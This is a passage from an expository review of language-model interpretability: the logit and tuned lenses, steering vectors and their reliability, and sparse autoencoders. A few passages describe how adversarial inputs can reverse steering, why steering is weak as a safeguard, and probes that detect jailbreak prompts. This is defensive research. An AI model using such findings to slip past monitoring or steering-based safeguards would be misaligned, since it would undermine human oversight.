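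The combined evidence supports the causal claim that the model forms s₂ early and passes it to the answer position mainly through the first four latent steps. The lens alone could not support this claim. The third input, x₃, takes a separate route. Correcting it at the latent steps recovered nothing, while correcting it at the answer position after the second layer recovered 100%.

On problems with four or more calculations, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate values from the same type of model. Part of the reason is that some steps don't require the full previous value. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, gives a result that depends only on the previous value's remainder after division by 5, so the model can discard everything else about that value. A correct answer to a long problem therefore doesn't prove that the model computed every step.

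Interventions can also confirm that a model uses the values the lens finds. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained looped models to follow chains of up to 11 relations between entities. On chains of 14 relations, the lens could still recover the later intermediate entities in one of the models, with peak probabilities of about 0.9. The researchers then replaced the state at position 5 with one from a chain that had the same relations but a different starting entity. In 73.4% of 64 cases, the model's final answer changed to the one that followed from the replacement, which shows that the state at that position influenced the later calculation.

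### When the expected token is missing

Information missing from the lens's output may still be in the state in a form that W_U doesn't read, as may have happened with "plasma" in GPT-2. Nadaf (2026) investigated this in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, using 12 simple tasks and six models. For each task, Nadaf computed a function vector, a kind of steering vector, by subtracting the average state on prompts without worked examples from the average state on prompts with them. Adding this vector can make the model perform the task without examples.

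In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked more than 10% of the time, but the correct token appeared among the lens's top ten less than 10% of the time, even at the best layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the vector produced the correct capital city for 88% of countries, while the lens showed it for at most 5.6%. The opposite happened in three combinations.

Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vectors work through information the lens can't detect. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the main lens readings come from the model without the vector. The 5.6% is from the last layer, where the lens gives the model's real output, so it means that the unsteered model was not about to name the capital. The scoring also favoured the vectors, which succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in a short generated text, whereas the lens had to show the answer's first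 token immediately.

A follow-up experiment with probes is more convincing. In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the first letter of a word appeared in the lens's top ten for only 8% of the test words. A two-layer network trained on the same kind of states identified the letter for 91% at layer 38 of 42. An identical network that Nadaf trained on shuffled labels reached only 35%, so the first network had not just learned which letters are common. The states contained information about the letter that could not be decoded with W_U.

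On a task about the colours of objects, the probes had the right answer in their top ten at least 82% of the time on every model, but the networks with shuffled labels did as well or better, because there are so few common colours that a list of ten usually includes the right one. Overall, the probes recovered hidden information in five of the ten cases. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since another decoder might find it.

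Like the Jacobian lens, the logit lens has difficulty with concepts that have no token of their own, such as "photosynthesis". *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond long words. Oskin trained a transformer whose units act as detectors that a person can read. Most of the detectors in its MLPs responded to specific contexts, but only about half had outputs that corresponded to a category of words. The rest tended to involve abstract concepts, which became readable as tokens only in the final layers. A researcher who relied on the vocabulary to interpret such a model would miss much of what happens in the middle layers.

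### Why researchers still choose the untrained lens

The strongest reason to choose the logit lens is that it adds no trained parts that could supply the answer, as a translator could supply "Rome" in the Colosseum example. Nadaf therefore used it as the main method and used trained decoders only as checks.

Those checks also show that the type of trained lens matters. Nadaf's version of the tuned lens could rescale and shift each entry of a state but couldn't mix entries, so it couldn't undo a rotation. It recovered almost none of the missing answers, but we can infer little from this about how many a full translator would recover.

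Availability is another reason. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, compared the two lenses as ways to predict whether a model's answer to a question is correct. They could test the logit lens on all six models but the tuned lens on only three, because no public translators existed for the others. For each layer, they calculated measures such as the rank of the chosen token and the spread of the probabilities, then trained a classifier on these measures. The table gives the classifier's AUROC scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

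| Model | Logit lens, TriviaQA | Tuned lens, TriviaQA | Logit lens, MMLU | Tuned lens, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.760 |

The logit lens did slightly better in all six comparisons, so training translators would not have helped here. The results were similar partly because the most informative measures came from the last layer, where the two lenses are the same. When Liu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer, neither lens was consistently better. A classifier can also use distorted readings as long as they differ between right and wrong answers, whereas a person reading the tokens needs them to make sense.

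Whether the logit lens is suitable often depends on which layers are being studied. Gurgurov and colleagues limited their counts to the last ten layers, where the logit lens gives readable results, and Datta and colleagues' main finding also concerns the end of the network. Drift and bias make the logit lens a poor choice for early layers. Gupta and colleagues wanted to follow predictions from the first layer onwards, so they used the tuned lens, and they checked one of its results without any lens.

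In that experiment, Pythia-6.9B answered multiple-choice questions with the options A, B, C and D. The tuned lens showed all four letters rising to the top of the list in the first half of the model, while the choice between them came later. If this is right, patching in a state from a different task at an early layer should do little harm, because the model still has time to move the letters to the top. Gupta and colleagues patched in states from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter after early patches, but answered "positive" or "negative" after late ones. The change happened at about the layer the tuned lens had indicated.

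## How steering vectors went from a forum post to a common method

Chang and colleagues made the vector they added to PersonaPlex by subtracting the model's states in one condition from its states in another. *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, which Alex Turner and four colleagues posted on LessWrong on 13 May 2023, had used the same kind of subtraction to change what a language model writes. The group had first tried it on a small network trained to find cheese in a maze. They took the difference between the network's states with and without the cheese. When they subtracted this difference from the network's states during a run, it behaved as if the cheese weren't there.

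For the language model, the team chose GPT2-XL, which nostalgebraist had used for the logit lens. They called the method activation addition.

### Activation addition step by step

1. Choose two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each prompt and store the residual stream states at one layer.
3. Subtract the second prompt's states from the first prompt's, position by position. The result is the steering vector.
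4. Multiply it by a coefficient.
5. Run the model on a new prompt, add the scaled vector to the states at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

As a formula, the state at position t after layer ℓ becomes

h′_ℓ,t = h_ℓ,t + c · (h⁺_ℓ,t − h⁻_ℓ,t)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the states from the two contrasting prompts and c is the coefficient. Nothing is trained, and the model's weights stay the same.

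In the post's first example, the new prompt is "I hate you because", the coefficient is 5, and the addition happens after six of the model's 48 layers. The tokens line up like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | start marker | I | hate | you | because |
| Added, times 5 | start marker | Love | (space) | | |
| Subtracted, times 5 | start marker | H | ate | | |

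Both short prompts begin with the same marker, so their states at position 0 are identical and cancel out. GPT-2 splits "Hate" into two tokens, so the team padded "Love" with a space to match. The vector therefore changes only the states at "I" and "hate". The model predicts the next word at "because", so attention blocks in later layers have to carry any effect to that position.

Without steering, GPT2-XL continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

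The vector's position in the prompt matters. When the team added a wedding vector at the end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", the most likely next words included "party" and "photographer". These words fit the topic but not the sentence, perhaps because the model had no later position in which to recover from the change.

The added vectors can also be very large. With a coefficient of 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as long as the hidden states it was added to. The team said it was surprised that the model still produced coherent text.

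### Selected samples and measured effects

The team chose the "Love" completion as the best of 30 because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity. Most other examples in the post were the best of three. The team disclosed this and shared a notebook for reproducing the samples, but readers can't judge from these samples how often steering works.

The post also described failures. An hour's search produced no vector that made the model speak French. A commenter later built one from 56 separate additions, but the French made little sense. A vector meant to make the model shout after every mention of a goose produced gibberish. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect, and the difference in the vectors' lengths did not explain why.

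One of the post's recommendations rested on weak evidence. The team said that adding "Love" worked much better when they also subtracted "Hate". A commenter compared the two versions without knowing which was which, and judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the pair more loving 12 times. When asked for evidence, Turner replied that early tests had favoured pairs but he had no experiment to cite.

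Two controls made the main result more convincing. Adding random vectors of the same length as the unscaled anger vector hardly changed the character of the text, so the anger vector's effect did not come from just any disturbance to GPT2-XL. The team also tried adding the difference between the starting embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" after 20 layers. This had little effect, so the anger vector must have depended on what the first 20 layers had computed, and using it was not the same as adding a word to the prompt.

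The team then measured perplexity on sentences that GPT-4 had written about weddings and about shipping. Adding a wedding vector with a coefficient of 1 after 10 to 17 layers improved the model's predictions on wedding sentences without making those on shipping sentences worse. Before layer 9, the same vector made predictions on shipping sentences clearly worse. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 also began to make predictions worse.

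The "Love" example used layer 6 and a coefficient of 5, which is outside the range in which the wedding vector was harmless. The team conceded that some of their demonstrations probably did degrade the model. The measurements support only the claim that steering the model mildly towards one topic, at well-chosen layers, need not harm its predictions about another, which is a narrower claim than the samples suggest.

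To compare steering with prompting, the team put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. This also helped on sentences about weddings, but it hurt on sentences about shipping. The team acknowledged that nobody who wanted the model to discuss weddings would write such a prompt. The test therefore shows that steering differs from inserting a word, but it provides little evidence about whether steering works better than a good instruction.

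### Earlier steering vectors

Adding a vector to change a model's output was not new in 2023, a point made near the top of the post. Image-generation researchers had done it years earlier. In 2016, Tom White described a "smile vector", the average internal code for smiling faces minus the average for other faces. Adding it to a face's code made the face smile. White also found that women smiled more often than men in the training photographs, so a carelessly computed smile vector also made faces less masculine.

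The closest work on language models was by Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They kept a small GPT-2 model frozen and searched for a vector z that would make it produce a chosen sentence x:

ẑ = argmax_z Σ log p(x_t | x_<t, z)

The sum runs over the tokens of the sentence, and p is the probability the model gives each token when z is added to its states. The search starts from a random vector and uses gradient descent to raise this sum. For "I love dogs", it ends with a vector that makes the model write "I love dogs". The reconstructions were almost perfect. Subramani and colleagues could also change a sentence's sentiment by adding and subtracting such vectors.

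The post replaced the search with a subtraction that needed only two short runs of the model, so Turner's team could try a new idea in minutes. Subramani and colleagues had needed a new round of gradient descent for every sentence. Turner's team also used their vector to push whatever the model was writing towards a theme, rather than to store a particular sentence as Subramani's did.

This distinction also affects what we can infer about the model when a vector works. Gradient descent can find a vector that forces the desired output along a direction the model never normally uses. Subtracting one ordinary state from another involves no fitting to an output, so if the resulting vector works, the model probably already represents something like the property along that direction. The team presented their results as evidence that some properties correspond to directions in the residual stream,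 although a direction that works on a few chosen prompts may not have the same meaning in every context.

The post claimed to be the first to steer a language model this way without optimisation, though commenters disputed how much that added to earlier work. Soon afterwards, Kenneth Li and colleagues independently published Inference-Time Intervention, which steers a model towards true statements. It trains probes on labelled true and false statements to choose which attention heads to change, and needs dozens to hundreds of examples.

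### The preprint and its later version

In August 2023, the team turned the post into a preprint, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), with Gavin Leech as an additional author. They replaced the GPT-4 sentences with 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Half of the documents contained wedding-related words. The wedding vector improved the model's predictions more on documents with more of these words, and made almost no difference on unrelated documents.

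They also measured how often steering changed the topic. For the prompt about going up to a friend, they generated 200 completions with the vector added at each layer in turn. At the best layer, the sixth, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. On nearly 30,000 factual questions, the wedding vector barely changed how often the right answer was among the model's top guesses.

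These tests were larger and less open to cherry-picking than the post's samples. But they mostly used one topic and one old model, and they compared the steered model only with the unsteered one. A later version of the paper, retitled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, reported tests against competing methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives some of the results.

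| Method | Toxicity, web prompts | Toxicity, /pol/ | Disfluency, /pol/ | Reviews turned negative | Disfluency, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 | 0.323 | 19.3 | 20.7% | 17.2 |
| Activation addition | 0.101 | 0.305 | 48.0 | 39.5% | 29.2 |
| Prompting | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26.5% | 17.9 |
| Model arithmetic with a classifier | 0.090 | 0.205 | 18.7 | 47.1% | 17.0 |

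Lower scores are better for toxicity and disfluency. Disfluency is the perplexity of the generated text under another language model. /pol/ is a collection of posts from a notoriously abusive message board. In the review test, the model had to continue a positive film review in a negative tone. Model arithmetic combines the outputs of several models, so it needs more preparation than activation addition.

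Steering changed the text in the intended direction. It beat prompting on the reviews, but its output was much less fluent, and model arithmetic did better on every measure. Turner and colleagues write that activation addition at first seemed to match the best methods for reducing toxicity, but stronger methods then appeared, and standardised tests showed that its advantage did not hold across datasets. In the later abstract, they also qualify their 2023 claim that the method "preserves off-target model performance" with the word "sometimes".

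On his website, Leech calls the later version the ICLR 2025 version, after the conference, but he lists the work as a preprint, so the label alone is not evidence that the conference accepted it.

### Averages over many pairs

A vector made from one pair of prompts contains every difference between them. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and in the words that usually follow them. The obvious remedy is to average over many pairs, as White had done with faces.

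Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this for language models. For N pairs of examples, their vector is

v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺_i − h⁻_i)

where h⁺_i comes from an example that shows the behaviour, such as a factual answer, and h⁻_i from one that shows the opposite, such as a made-up answer. If the unrelated differences vary independently from pair to pair, averaging 100 pairs shrinks them to about a tenth of their usual size and leaves the shared difference intact. It can't remove anything that differs in the same way every time. If the factual answer is always option A, the vector will also push the model towards "A".

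Turner's team added their vector to a few positions at the start of the prompt, while contrastive activation addition adds a single vector at every position after the user's prompt. A positive coefficient strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Rimsky and colleagues tested the method on the chat version of Llama 2, a much more capable model than GPT-2.

In August 2023, Rimsky also posted on LessWrong, under the current name Nina Panickssery, about steering a chat model away from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Turner was the last author of the resulting paper. *Angular Steering* (2025), which proposes rotating a model's states instead of adding to them, cites that paper as a long paper in the proceedings of ACL 2024, a peer-reviewed language processing conference. The averaged method therefore has a clear record of peer review, which the original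 method lacks.

In October 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a preprint on a broader programme called representation engineering, which covers both reading properties such as honesty from a model's states and changing the states to control those properties. One of its methods collects the differences from many pairs, as contrastive activation addition does, but uses the direction in which they vary most instead of their average. By 2025 the area was large enough for a survey in a refereed journal. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) present representation engineering as an alternative to rewriting prompts and fine-tuning models.

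Other work also suggests that steering had become a common method by then. Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024) teach it in *Steering* as a technique that had developed rapidly over the previous year. With their ICLR paper *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee and colleagues (2025) released software that applies rules such as refusing requests about hate speech while answering others normally. The post's goose experiment had failed to put a condition into the vector itself. The newer method checks the condition separately to determine whether to steer. Researchers also steer with features from sparse autoencoders, which do not require contrasting prompts.

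### How reliable steering is

A steering vector can work well on average and still have the opposite effect on many prompts. Suppose a vector raises the probability of the desired answer by 30 percentage points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on another 30. The average across all 100 prompts is a gain of 15 points.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier studies had mostly reported aggregate results on prompts like those used to make the vectors. They tested contrastive activation addition on a much wider range of behaviours, using chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B, and looked at individual inputs. The effects varied greatly, and for a substantial share of inputs the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2024.

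Part of the explanation was that the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even when the training pairs were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard in the other. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the behaviour or the examples that define it, although the evidence covers only two models.

The vectors also had weaker effects when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They carried over best when the unsteered model already tended to behave in the desired way. This is a problem for using steering as a safeguard, because a safeguard matters most when the model would otherwise misbehave.

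Using more examples may not solve the problem. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao et al., 2025), an ICLR workshop paper, found little benefit from using more than about 80 examples to build a vector. This suggests that noise in the average is not the main cause of failure, since larger samples would have reduced it. The paper also found that steering worked reliably only on inputs similar to the examples, that adversarial inputs could reverse its effect, and that it worsened the model's perplexity, though larger models degraded less.

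Another approach uses the optimisation that activation addition had avoided. The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports on a paper that used gradient descent to fit each vector to a single example. Some of these vectors affected behaviours such as refusal and making up false information across many other inputs. Optimisation can therefore find a general direction from very little data, although not every vector found this way will necessarily generalise.

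Until 2025, researchers tested most steering methods on datasets designed for those methods, so the methods were hard to compare with each other or with simpler alternatives. In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that tested many of them on the same tasks with two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A language model graded each reply on whether it contained the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a reply that received a zero on any of them scored zero overall.

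On AxBench, prompting did best at steering, and fine-tuning came second. Activation addition beat prompting in the film review test, but that test counted only whether the sentiment changed and reported fluency separately. AxBench gives a lower score to a method that damages the text to get the concept in. The two studies also used different models, prompts and steering methods.

AxBench also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a model's states, and the difference between two averages was among the best. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore still be poor at controlling what the model writes. The benchmark gives developers who can change the prompt little reason to prefer a steering vector.

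Reliability remained an open problem in 2026. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis from February, acknowledged that contrastive activation addition can steer many behaviours but focused on explaining its erratic effects. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, from the same month, proposed a more selective form of steering and still cited the preprint that grew out of the 2023 post.

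Other work from 2026 suggests that how well steering works depends heavily on the task. Nadaf's function vectors worked well for capital cities but much less well for some other tasks. Steering also helped Chang and colleagues' speech model handle interruptions, when there was no time to rewrite a prompt.

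## How sparse autoencoders went from an interim report to wide use

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to search a large collection of a model's internal states for recurring directions, then work out what each one means. They don't have to choose a property beforehand, as they do when making a steering vector from contrasting prompts.

In December 2022, three researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) on the Alignment Forum. It showed that the method could work on artificial data. The researchers called the post an interim research report and warned that it was not a polished research product.

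### More concepts than dimensions

Many neurons, the units inside an MLP, respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to find a concept by looking at a single neuron. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

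One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. In September 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks can learn to do this when the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three directions spread evenly around a circle:

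f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only f₁ is active, with strength 2, the state is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct strengths. If f₁ and f₂ are both active with strength 1, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The same method then identifies the right features but halves their strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and the state is (0, 0). Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

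To undo superposition, a researcher has to find the directions that represent features without knowing them in advance. Many standard methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), can find at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Sparse dictionary learning can find more, because it assumes that only a few are active in any one state. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already applied it to a transformer, using a single dictionary of directions for the states from different layers. According to Bricken and colleagues, however, that dictionary had fewer directions than the states had dimensions, so it could not have contained the extra features that superposition implies.

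### The autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer. It takes a state x from a fixed place in the language model, turns it into a list of coefficients c, and tries to rebuild x from them:

c = ReLU(W_e · x + b_e)

x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_J d_J

W_e and b_e are numbers set by training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors d₁ to d_J are the learned features, which together form the dictionary. J is usually larger than the number of entries in x. Training minimises

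L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_J|)

The reconstruction error is the squared length of x − x̂. This error alone can't identify the right features. In the example above, the state (2, 0) equals 2f₁, but it also equals 3f₁ + f₂ + f₃, because the three directions add up to zero. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases.

The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients, is 2 for the version with one feature and 5 for the version with three, so training favours the sparser one. The number α sets how much weight training gives to sparsity relative to accuracy. Each feature vector must have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the vectors longer and the coefficients smaller.

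The penalty also shrinks coefficients that should be large. A commenter on the interim report gave an example. If the loss for guessing the number 2 is the squared error plus the guess, the best guess is 1.5.

### Artificial data with known features

Sharkey and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder recovers the true features by making artificial data whose features they knew. For the features, they drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. They made each artificial state by adding about five of these directions, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. Some features appeared more often than others. The autoencoder received only the finished states.

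They scored the result by mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/G) · Σ_g max_j cos(d_j, f_g)

The score is the average cosine of the angle between each true feature and the learned feature closest to it in direction. If the cosines for three true features were 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the score would be 0.8. Learned features that aren't the closest match to any true feature don't affect the score, so a dictionary could contain many spurious features and still score well.

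With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely. Values of α from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked, as did dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary, although larger dictionaries needed a stronger penalty. This slightly surprised Sharkey and colleagues, because the autoencoder could have rebuilt the data accurately from the wrong features. It did so when the penalty was too weak, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that the features are right.

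Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of success. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features should match, while wrong dictionaries can differ in many ways. On the artificial data, agreement did peak at the correct size.

They then trained autoencoders on MLP states from a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. The results differed from those on the artificial data. Agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4, and even a dictionary of 102,400 features had no dead features, which are features that never become active. On the artificial data, dictionaries that were too large had contained some.

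The mismatch could mean that the model had more than 100,000 features, or that the method had not worked. Sharkey and colleagues called the evidence for the large number very weak and listed seven possible reasons for the mismatch. For example, the autoencoders might have been too small or trained too briefly, or real features might not be single fixed directions. They added that if the number was right, extracting the features of a large model might take more compute than training it.

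In a later comment, Sharkey regretted publishing the number, because many people had read too much into it despite the warnings. He also strongly suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained. The team had also mistakenly divided the sparsity penalty in the loss by the number of features in the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary's size halved the penalty on each feature. This made good settings harder to find.

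### From forum replications to a conference paper

The next results also appeared informally, in *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides about work that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did in January and February 2023. The slides describe a much smaller language model, with MLP states of 64 numbers. The plots for this model looked much more like those from the artificial data.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers could not rerun it. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a June 2023 forum post, repeated the experiment on artificial data and released new code. Over the next few weeks, Logan Smith, Hoagy Cunningham and Robert Huben posted results on real language models. One feature Smith found detected dollar signs in mathematical formulas.

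This work became a preprint in September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues write that the interim report motivated their work and that they build on it. They also cite its artificial-data experiment as evidence that an L1 penalty can recover true features. Sharkey supervised the project and coauthored the paper, so it is not an example of independent researchers adopting the method.

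Its main addition was a set of tests on real models. The team moved from MLP states to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and scored features with an automatic procedure developed at OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity in other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features in one dictionary, one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

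On average, the learned features scored well above the residual stream's own dimensions, random directions and PCA. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the scoring method may partly explain this, because later features are often best explained by their effect on the output, and GPT-4 did not see that effect.

The paper also contains causal evidence. The team used activation patching to replace some of the features in sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model has to choose a name, with those from a sentence with a different name. They needed to patch fewer autoencoder features than PCA components to move the output equally close to the other sentence's output. In a separate test, removing a feature that responded to apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token.

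However, the reconstructions lost a lot of information. Replacing the states after one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. The method also worked less well on MLP states, where many features were dead. The paper passed peer review at ICLR, whose proceedings list it under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

### Anthropic's one-layer model

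Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in the Transformer Circuits Thread on 4 October 2023, about three weeks after the preprint. The two projects had developed in parallel. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already proposed dictionary learning as one way to handle superposition. An Anthropic researcher also wrote in the comments on the interim report that the company had been working on very similar things.

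Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on dictionary learning, and especially on sparse autoencoders, while Anthropic was exploring several approaches. They describe the interim report's method as similar to the one they chose, but they don't say they took theirs from it. In summarizing the report, they mistakenly say its six-layer model has one layer.

"Towards Monosemanticity" gives two reasons for choosing an autoencoder over more sophisticated algorithms. An autoencoder could handle a very large dataset, in this case eight billion activation vectors. A stronger algorithm might also extract features that the language model itself could not access. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP, so its ability to separate features should be similar to that of the model's own MLP layers.

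The new study examined a deliberately simple model, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, in far more detail. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096. One of its features responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of training tokens were Arabic, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron behaved the same way. A very similar feature appeared in a dictionary trained on a second copy of the model, which had a different random starting point.

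The researchers had picked this example because it was easy to check, so they also had someone rate 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. On a scale where scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable", the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The rater was one of the paper's authors, but the gap is large, and automatic scoring also favoured the features. When the team replaced the MLP's states with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides.

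The study also cast doubt on the interim report's assumption that there is a correct dictionary size. In the dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to Base64 text. In the dictionary of 4,096, three did: one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to Base64 that encodes readable text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suspect that a small dictionary summarizes the model's features and a larger one adds detail, which would make finding the exact size less important.

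The Base64 example is also good evidence for the method's main advantage. To train a probe for the distinction between kinds of Base64, a researcher would have had to think of it first, and probably nobody would have.

### Larger models and new doubts

In May 2024, Anthropic published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. OpenAI trained autoencoders on GPT-4. Its version replaces the L1 penalty, which shrinks the coefficients, with a rule that keeps only the k largest for each state. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* described sparse autoencoders as a popular tool and cited the interim report among the method's sources.

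The same paper found that standard quality scores for autoencoders were broadly similar whether the transformer had been trained or had random weights, which raised a doubt about how researchers judge the method. Bricken and colleagues had tried something similar by shuffling their model's weights. They found that many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and they couldn't make much sense of the others. Standard scores can therefore be similar even when people notice a difference when they read the examples, so a good score is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

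Another problem follows from the sparsity penalty. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, study feature splitting and a fault they call absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has partly replaced it. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "the word short" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Using both features adds 2 to the penalty. A single feature that points halfway between them can rebuild the same state with a coefficient of only about 1.41, so the autoencoder can lower its loss by learning a combined feature for "short" and leaving the "begins with S" feature inactive on that word. A researcher who used the general feature as a detector would miss "short" without warning.

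### Google DeepMind's negative results

Most early studies examined whether the features made sense to people. In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a forum post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, about whether the features were useful. The team did not think the results suited a paper but thought other researchers might benefit from seeing them.

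The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including those that use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The researchers tested their detectors on kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. They had expected autoencoder features to help here, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training examples than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every dimension of a state.

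The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and outperformed those built on autoencoder features. Smith and colleagues concluded that linear probes work very well and take little compute, and said their team would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment".

A larger study reached a similar conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe under difficult conditions, such as scarce data, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Autoencoder probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but combining them with other methods did not consistently beat combining the other methods alone. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda are authors of both studies, so the two are not fully independent. The larger study passed peer review at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

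A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. They had hoped autoencoders would do better, so it is less likely that they chose the comparisons to produce a negative result.

One commenter on the DeepMind post distinguished problems with sparse autoencoders in particular, such as poor reconstructions and blurred features, from cases where a simple method does equally well. The commenter argued that these cases show the task was easier than people thought, so an earlier success on it was weaker support for autoencoders. For example, researchers had used autoencoder features to remove gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. The commenter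 thought such cases should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole, because they suggest that its methods seldom beat simple alternatives.

The DeepMind result is only weak evidence for that broader conclusion. The method that performed best, a linear probe, also reads the model's internal states, so the experiment is evidence for one way of reading them over another.

The choice of task also favoured probes, because the researchers knew which concept they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. The strongest case for autoencoders is that they can find concepts nobody has thought to label. But when Kantamneni and colleagues tried autoencoders on problems closer to discovery, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, simple methods achieved similar results. A linear probe is the better first choice for detecting a known concept with labelled examples.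 An autoencoder can still suggest ideas for discovery, but the researcher then has to test them in another way.

### Use and criticism in 2026

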